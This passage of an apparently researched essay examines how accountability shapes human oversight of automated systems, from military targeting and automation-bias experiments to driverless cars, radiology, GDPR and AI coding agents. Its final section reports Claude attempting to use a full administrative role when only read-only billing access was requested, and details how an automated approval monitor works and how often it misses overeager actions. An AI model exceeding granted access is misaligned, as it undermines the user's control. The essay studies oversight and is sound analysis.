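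After a real strike, the public may never learn what the machine did. Participants in these studies read that an AI chose the target, but months after the Minab strike it was still unclear whether AI had contributed. Leaders can also influence how people see a weapon. Michael Horowitz, who later presented the Pentagon's 2023 directive, found that Americans supported autonomous weapons more when he described them as more necessary. He argues that politicians and campaigners can shape public opinion because most people know little about the subject. Carpenter objected that his scenarios emphasised military necessity and ignored humanitarian costs. Even if she is right about what people think on reflection, a government defending a strike would probably emphasise necessity too.

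None of these studies tracked how people voted or what officials decided to buy. Lushenko expects leaders who lost a war after following a machine's advice could face anything from censure to removal from office. That is plausible, but a lost war is far more serious for a leader than one mistaken strike, and the strikes examined earlier rarely ended careers. Voters also weigh many other issues, so someone who blames a minister for a strike may still vote for the minister's party.

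Leaders' decisions depend on the blame they expect, which could be much more or less than the public would assign. Researchers could survey ministers, senior officers and procurement officials about how much blame they would expect with and without an operator.

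## Experiments on how accountability changes the behaviour of operators

A leader who fears blame may keep an officer involved in the decision, but this protects civilians only if the officer catches the machine's mistakes. Psychologists have run only a few experiments on whether people check a machine more carefully when they expect to have to justify their actions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, although there is at least one more, with professional pilots.

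### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the best-known experiment, in which students worked on a simplified flight simulation. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes this kind of simulation in detail. Participants use a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and must also press a button whenever a gauge enters its red zone or the aircraft passes a marked point on a map. An automated aid announces most of these events and recommends a response.

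The researchers plant two kinds of mistake. Sometimes the aid fails to report an event, and a student who therefore misses it makes an error of omission. At other times the aid recommends an action that the gauges or the map contradict, and a student who follows the recommendation makes an error of commission.

Skitka's report shows how common these errors are without added accountability. Of its 80 students, half had the aid, and they knew that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of six false instructions. They guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain these errors. The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded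 correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

In the 2000 experiment, some students expected to have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. They also did better on the task as a whole, according to Cummings (2006) in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that omission errors came from lapses in vigilance, and that commission errors came partly from ignoring other information and partly from believing that the aid had better judgment.

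This supports the idea that accountability makes people check. But the students were held accountable for being right, whereas the Israeli intelligence officer complained of constant pressure to produce more targets.

### Pilots, combat identification and hiring

The result did not fully carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots simulated flights with similar traps. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

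Pilots already answer to airlines and regulators, so an experimenter may be able to add little accountability pressure. If that explains the result, requiring another signature would do little to change the behaviour of an officer who already knows that a bad strike could end their career.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, ran an experiment that comes closer to targeting. They asked 52 students to identify enemies in a simulated combat task using an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but accountability removed this difference. Both aids failed often enough that students were regularly reminded to check. An army would presumably demand more reliable software, so its officers would get fewer reminders.

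Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough to make them check more. In *Check the box!* (2023), participants used an AI system's recommendations to choose job applicants. Those who were warned about system errors checked more, but those who were reminded of their responsibility did not. A reminder is weaker pressure than expecting to be interviewed about one's choices, but a rule that merely names the responsible officer may work more like the reminder.

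Accountability can also slow people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy took more time. An officer who has only seconds to decide can't respond to accountability by taking more time.

### Nine countries and a military academy

Most people who follow a machine's advice in an experiment face no consequences if the advice is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries under these conditions. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. A human analyst or an AI program then recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their own answer.

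Participants changed their answer in 23% of cases. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge are the most likely to trust AI too much, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits.

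These rates are hard to interpret as automation bias, though, because they include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five aircraft, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow the advice of a well-tested program.

A follow-up study casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's assumption that ordinary adults would do this task much as junior military personnel would. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Compared with 702 members of the earlier sample who were similar in age and education, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the program.

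The researchers tentatively attribute the cadets' greater care to military education and experience with AI. Cadets may also be more careful because they expect to answer for such decisions one day, but the study can't separate this from their training or from the kind of person who chooses West Point. The cadets did not have to justify their answers, and they received only a little course credit for taking part.

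People with years of professional responsibility can also be misled by automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

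Reliance can also grow with use. In Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher reports that people came to rely more on AI systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. An officer might therefore check carefully in the first week and much less by the hundredth, even if the penalty for a mistake stayed the same. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most of the experiments were short.

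### How much of the outcome depends on the person

Even an officer who checks everything may change few outcomes if the machine is usually right. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure the human contribution:

human share = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the outcome, such as whether a weapon fires, and *Y* is the machine's classification of the target. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has none. H(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know the machine's classification. The share is 0 if the classification fully determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing it doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

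Suppose that half the vehicles on a road are tanks and half are buses. A machine labels each vehicle and is equally accurate with both types. An officer catches every error and never overrules a correct label, so the weapon fires at half the vehicles and H(*Z*) is one bit. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the officer overrules it 10% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is:

H(*Z* | *Y*) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

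The officer's share is therefore 47%. It falls quickly as the machine improves:

| Machine's accuracy | Officer's share |
|---|---|
| 60% | 97% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |

This example also shows a weakness in the measure. With the most accurate machine, the officer has a share of only 8% but still saves every bus that the machine would have destroyed. An officer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. The measure captures how far a person's choices depart from the machine's advice, not whether those choices protect anyone. Douer and Meyer use it more cautiously, assuming that meaningful human control requires at least some causal share in the outcome.

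In one application of the model, a weapon's operator makes the final decision. The operator and the machine each have different, imperfect evidence about the target. Once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share drops below 20%. This is a best case, because it assumes that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the machine is and faces no time pressure.

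The share rises again if the operator and the machine's designers disagree strongly about which errors are worse. When the machine is three times as good as the operator and their thresholds for firing differ more than tenfold, the share rises from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%. Accountability could create such a difference by making the operator more afraid of killing a family than the designers were. The operator would then spare more civilians but also reject more genuine targets.

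Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* later compared the model with behaviour in two laboratory experiments. The calculated share of responsibility correlated strongly with the share participants actually had and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task but had a much better machine, who relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than they should have according to the model. Most people, then, seem to notice when they contribute little. An officer who is fully responsible on paper may correctly sense that approving or checking a target rarely changes anything, and so have little motive to check the next one.

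### Using a machine to escape blame

People might also respond to accountability by handing the decision to a machine. Cummings worries that software for weapons or medicine can become a "moral buffer" that lets its users distance themselves from the harm they do.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether delegating to a machine reduces blame. The 149 participants solved logic puzzles, and each then chose whether another person's bonus would depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm that performed equally well for others. Each participant could also raise or lower the pay of the person responsible for their own bonus by up to €4, depending on how that person had chosen and whether the bonus was lost.

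The table shows the average adjustments in euro cents. They are all positive, so escaping blame here meant getting a larger reward, not a smaller fine.

| Available delegate | Failed with own work | Failed after delegating | Succeeded with own work | Succeeded after delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 73 | 83 | 203 | 209 |
| Machine | 85 | 130 | 238 | 270 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine received 44 cents more than people who had relied on their own work, a statistically significant difference. Those who had delegated to another person received 10 cents more, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

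The evidence for that contrast is weak. The machine's advantage over the human delegate was about 35 cents, with a standard error of 27 cents by a rough calculation from the published figures, so it could easily be due to chance. People who delegated to a machine also received somewhat more after a success, though not significantly, so perhaps the others simply approved of using the machine.

The effect was also small. In this experiment, delegating to a machine narrowed the gap between the rewards for success and failure by only about 8%, from €1.53 to €1.40. In the invented model of a blame-avoiding official, blaming the machine had to cut the official's share of the blame by about two-fifths before full autonomy became better for the official than signing off on decisions when nobody questioned the signature.

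When the delegate was a machine, 56% of participants delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person. This difference could be chance, so participants did not clearly try to use the machine as an excuse. Those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate to either kind of delegate. They seem to have been trying to get the best result for the other person.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated more when they could delegate a task to a machine. Participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the roll themselves. When they could instead tell a machine how far to favour profit over accuracy, without having to tell it to lie, only 12% to 16% stayed honest. Machines also followed fully dishonest instructions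 much more often than human delegates did, according to the summary in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026).

A commander could do something similar by asking a targeting system for more targets without telling anyone to accept weaker evidence. Cheating for a little money is very different from killing, though, and the participants were probably protecting their self-image more than avoiding punishment. The experiments therefore show how a vague goal can make wrongdoing easier, but not how people behave when they expect an inquiry. An inquiry that examined the commander's goals as well as the orders would make this way of avoiding responsibility less attractive.

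### When accountability should improve checking

The effect of accountability depends on what a person has to justify. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts distinguishes accountability for how they reach conclusions from accountability for whether those conclusions are right. Judging the process has an advantage in targeting, because the army may never learn who was in a building it destroyed. But a reviewer who asks only whether the officer followed the procedure may get only a completed checklist. It would be better to ask which evidence the officer examined and what would have made the officer refuse.

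The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. Wilkins cites a review which found that accountability helps most when people know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, and don't know what their audience thinks. Officers usually know whether their superiors want more strikes, and when their superiors do, officers may put their effort into defending an approval instead of looking for reasons to refuse. They would find it harder to tailor their decisions to a reviewer from outside the chain of command who examined both approvals and refusals.

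The officer also needs enough time and few competing tasks. In the flight simulation, students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, which stayed in the red zone for up to ten seconds. Checking whether a house still belongs to a militant can take hours. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts were affected as well as beginners, and simple practice did not solve the problem. Threatening to punish officers doesn't make it easier for them to watch several screens at once.

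Independent information is probably the hardest condition to meet. The students had gauges they knew were always right, whereas an officer may have only the file the software produced. An officer who checks more carefully may then only spend longer reading the same mistaken file, unless they can delay the strike while someone finds other evidence.

Operators control few of these conditions. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* attributes automation bias to technical design and organisations as well as to users. So to improve checking, accountability must also apply to the people who design the screen, set the pace and decide how many targets each officer reviews. Devitt argues that operators deserve blame only if they understand the situation, can intervene and are free to decide. Without those conditions, the threat of blame can do little to make them check.

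The laboratory tasks resemble targeting in that people classify uncertain objects with an imperfect aid, sometimes in seconds. They leave out danger, exhaustion, an enemy who tries to deceive the software, and superiors who want results. The accountability also differs, because a student expects a conversation with a researcher within the hour, while an officer faces a small chance of a much worse penalty, perhaps years later. The experiments make it plausible that accountability can improve checking, but their error rates are weak evidence about a real operations room.

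Armies could run a more realistic test during exercises by mixing known false targets into the software's proposals, giving officers different amounts of time and evidence, and telling only some of them that an outside reviewer would question their decisions. They could then compare how many false targets each group caught to see whether accountability had improved the officers' checking.

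## Driverless cars, aircraft, medicine and public offices

Civilian cases give clearer evidence than military ones of who is held responsible for a machine's mistakes, and whether that accountability keeps a human involved in the decision. When a car, an airliner or a hospital's software injures someone, investigators often publish their findings and courts can award damages. Armies keep most of their records secret, and victims of air strikes can rarely sue.

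### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard in that situation and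 had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, so only Vasquez could still brake hard.

Vasquez had more control than someone who is purely a moral crumple zone. Investigators found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly. But Uber had made it harder to stay attentive. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Managers seldom watched the footage from the cameras that filmed drivers, even though they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules in the year before the crash. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

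Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, which avoided a court precedent on liability (Fortune, 2018). A year later the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

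The crash had consequences for Uber beyond the settlement. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days later, and the company soon closed its programme in the state, according to Fortune (2019). When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Human control therefore tightened long before any court had punished anyone. Uber also improved the software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact in a simulation of the crash. Improvements like that eventually make a safety driver unnecessary.

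### Waymo without a driver

Alphabet's Waymo has removed the driver from its cars. Remote staff can give guidance when a car gets stuck, but software does the driving. If a Waymo causes an injury, the victim has no driver to sue, so the claim goes to the company and its insurers. California requires companies that run driverless cars to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages. The NTSB is investigating a 2026 crash in which a driverless Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

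Waymo can accept the blame for crashes partly because its cars have so few. According to the company's analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Deaths are harder to compare because, at the average American rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about three over that distance.

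A company might prefer to take all the blame for crashes if removing the driver prevents enough of them. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software, and the driver 67%. As a rough calculation, if a company always bears a third of the blame when a person is at the wheel, it answers for the equivalent of 33 of every 100 injury crashes. A driverless fleet with 82% fewer crashes has 18, so the company bears less blame even if it answers for all of them. On these assumptions, removing the driver reduces the company's blame if it cuts crashes by more than two-thirds. If a human backup takes only a fifth of the blame, as in the experiment by Awad and colleagues, a cut of just over 20% is enough.

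The calculation is crude. Waymo's 82% compares its cars with ordinary drivers, not with people supervising software, and the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. But it shows that a company can face less liability when it is fully responsible for a safe machine than when it is partly responsible for a more dangerous one.

Regulators can also hold Waymo to account when there is no driver to blame. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol traffic break, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site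 had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to drive themselves on city streets. The regulator put pressure on the company that could fix the software, and did so before anyone was hurt.

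### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has written a similar transfer of liability into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and lawfully without a person monitoring it. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, then becomes responsible for how the car drives itself. The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

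The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light in self-driving mode and injures a cyclist, prosecutors can't charge the user with a driving offence, but the regulator can fine the company, order it to make changes or suspend its authorisation. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates the cyclist and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to hide safety information from the regulator, and its managers can go to prison for it. In a similar American case, the driverless-car company Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal regulators a false report about a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

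The British user must still stay fit to drive, and if the car signals her to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving again after a set period. This could recreate the moral crumple zone that the Act otherwise removes, much as the American rules on autopilot handovers do for pilots. Whether it does will depend largely on whether the period is long enough for someone who has been reading a book to understand what is happening on the road. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court cases yet show how this will work.

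### Why airliners still have two pilots

Airlines could save money by putting fewer pilots in the cockpit. Since 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied two ways of doing this. One pilot could fly alone during the cruise while a colleague rests, or a single pilot could fly the whole route. Researchers from two aerospace institutes assessed the risks of both for the agency (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*).

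In June 2025 EASA concluded that research had not sufficiently shown that one pilot is as safe as two in current cockpits, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* explains that, before reconsidering, the agency wants cockpits that can help manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. EASA called single-pilot flights "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*.

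These are safety reasons, and blame would not explain the second pilot well. The pilot in command already answers for the flight, so an airline that only wanted someone to blame would need only one pilot. Airlines also bear much of the financial liability, whoever is flying. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, they must pay up to roughly $200,000 in compensation for a passenger's death without proof of fault.

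Cockpit crews have shrunk before. In 1981 an American presidential task force found that new airliners could fly safely without a flight engineer, and airlines gradually dropped the job despite union opposition. Pilots' unions welcomed the 2025 findings. They have jobs to protect as well as passengers, but the safety problem is real, since a lone pilot can fall ill or make a mistake that nobody else is there to catch. If safety is the reason for keeping the second pilot, that job should disappear once better cockpits make flying with one pilot as safe as flying with two. Accountability pressure would be easier to see in whether the last pilot stays.

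### Radiologists who disagree with the machine

In medicine, liability may keep a person involved in the decision but make it harder for that person to disagree with the machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and only the information about AI changed between versions.

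| What jurors read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The result gives radiologists a reason to follow the software's warnings even when they doubt them. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said of the AI that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". If 20 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the software flags 19 of them along with 98 healthy people, about five in six of its warnings are false alarms. A radiologist who correctly dismisses all 98 false alarms but also one real bleed could be sued over that patient. A colleague who acts on every warning sends 98 healthy people for unnecessary tests, but few of them will sue.

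The way a hospital organises the work can reduce this pressure. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand, close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved. An independent first reading is also a good way to preserve real control, if hospitals pay for enough time to do it properly. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses something.

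Similar pressure appears when AI recommends a treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues described to participants a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice about her chemotherapy dose. They repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and added German participants. Participants in both countries judged doctors less reasonable for rejecting advice to give the standard dose than for accepting it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, whether the doctor accepted the advice made little difference to their judgments.

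Doctors who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose also departed from normal practice, so the first result combines two reasons for disapproval. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates these reasons. Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose at 5.45 out of 7 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points in both cases. This is a modest effect from one hypothetical case, but it suggests that agreeing with the machine offers some legal protection whether or not the treatment is standard.

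None of these experiments observed doctors at work, but *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Liability may lead some doctors to defer to the machine, especially when it warns of disease. They would keep their formal role but have a reason to use less independent judgment.

Medicine also has a small counterpart to Waymo in IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a specialist interpreting them. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018. In its main trial, it detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease. Its maker accepted liability for its diagnoses. Patients who test positive still see a specialist, so the program has replaced a human in screening but not in treatment.

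### Human oversight in public offices

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan or a benefit. Organisations may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. All three exceptions require safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

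In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could not have got an explanation of the score, because the lender was unable to give one and SCHUFA would not have been required to.

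The ruling is based on what determined the result rather than on who signed it. The same test is right for an officer who approves nearly every target. But the ruling sets no exact limit on how much staff can rely on a score, so a lender could have them overrule a few scores for appearance's sake.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that even sincere oversight works. He reviewed 41 policies and found that they assume people can correct algorithms, while most research suggests they can't do so reliably. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges overrule software that assesses defendants, but often to detain people it recommended releasing. Green argues that oversight rules therefore make flawed systems seem safe enough to adopt, and let agency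 leaders and suppliers shift blame to frontline staff.

One of his examples is the first known wrongful arrest in the United States based on a faulty facial recognition match. The software's suppliers blamed the Detroit police for relying on it improperly. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. In 2024 the city paid the arrested man $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer make arrests based on facial recognition alone. Because that rule requires evidence from outside the software, it strengthens human control more than requiring another person to sign off would.

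Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, agencies publish evidence that it is suitable and that people can oversee it effectively. The plan would then need public approval through a democratic review. This would hold leaders accountable for adopting the system, which is the decision they control.

His evidence is stronger for the claim that people often oversee algorithms badly than for the claim that oversight rules legitimise bad algorithms. Agencies might have bought the same software without those rules, and he doesn't compare places with and without them. He also cites an exception to poor oversight in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

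### Does blame still require a human?

| Field | Who pays or faces punishment | Does a human stay? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars | Uber paid a settlement, and the safety driver was convicted | Yes, two per car after the crash | Unreliable software |
| Waymo | The company and its insurers pay, and regulators can restrict it | Only as a remote adviser | Few crashes, and a company that takes the liability |
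| Airliners | Airlines pay | Yes, two pilots | No proof that one is as safe |
| Radiology | Doctors, hospitals and their insurers | Yes, but with a reason to agree with the AI | Law, liability and imperfect software |
| Public offices | Agencies may pay, and frontline staff may face discipline | Often, at least formally | Legal requirements |

Accountability pressure doesn't always keep a human in control once a solvent organisation takes the liability and can show good safety data. Waymo is the clearest case, and IDx-DR is a more limited one. Airlines also take liability, but without such data that isn't enough to remove human pilots. In radiology, where much of the liability still falls on individual doctors, the doctors stay involved but have less freedom to disagree with the AI.

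Waymo's position could still change if a software error killed several children, because voters might react very strongly even if the company's average safety record barely moved. They could demand a driver in every car, or they could demand that Waymo pay heavily and fix the fault, as California did over the construction zones.

Armies meet only part of these conditions. A defence ministry can afford to pay compensation, but the family of someone killed in a foreign air strike can rarely make it pay, and no outside regulator can ground its drones until the ministry fixes the software. Waymo took on the driver's liability when it removed the driver, but an army could remove the operator without taking on any liability.

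## How much people still approve what AI agents do

Software developers who use AI agents choose many times a day between approving the agent's next action and letting it act alone. The companies that sell the agents record those choices, so there is better evidence about approval in programming than in targeting.

### What a permission prompt asks

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. Suppose a developer asks it to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. In manual mode, the agent can read her project files without approval, but before it runs a command that deletes branches, it stops and shows her the command. She can approve it, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about similar commands.

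Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists several modes, which differ in how often they interrupt her:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read project files, but not make most edits, run most commands or use the network |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and copy files |
| Auto | Anything that an automated check allows |
| Bypass | Almost anything, with no check |

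Even in bypass mode, the agent still asks about actions that the user or her employer has marked as always needing confirmation.

In auto mode, a second AI model replaces the developer as the approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the developer's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If the developer wrote only "clean up old branches", the model should block a command that deletes branches from her team's shared server, because she may have meant only those on her own computer. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to go back to asking her for approval.

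Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August, and Anthropic began extending it to most of its Claude apps in late October. OpenAI's agent, Codex, also offers an automated reviewer.

### How often people say yes

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. A better test of whether people read them is whether they notice a dangerous command.

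Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

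In this experiment, the automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Having testers review every command in addition to the check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

But the testers had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own projects and nobody would have blamed them for a deleted database. In Skitka's flight simulation, students who expected to justify their accuracy made fewer errors. Anthropic could repeat its study and tell half the testers that they would have to explain their approvals afterwards.

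Anthropic also sells the product that did well in this test. The check did worse in Anthropic's earlier results, missing 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible but leaves them responsible for noticing when an ordinary session has become high-stakes.

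Many users had stopped approving each action before the default changed. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, and 62% of users had used that mode or told the program to stop asking about commands. For these users, auto mode added a check.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and similarly found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction set off about ten actions. These developers exercise most of their control beforehand, like the captain of an Aegis warship, who decides in advance how much the system may do by itself.

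That control doesn't help if the agent goes beyond a reasonable plan. An Anthropic employee once asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated check stopped it.

### Lost control, or a different kind of supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the months before auto mode, when users who wanted fewer prompts could approve certain commands in advance, run the agent in a sandbox isolated from other systems, or turn the prompts off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the work an agent does between one user message and the next, and people with about ten sessions interrupted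 5% of turns, compared with about 9% among more experienced users.

These figures could mean that people gradually give up control as they get used to the agent. Anthropic thinks experienced users are changing how they oversee it, and that instead of approving each step, they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. It argues that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that a law requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, because they expect that people under such a rule would approve actions without really checking them.

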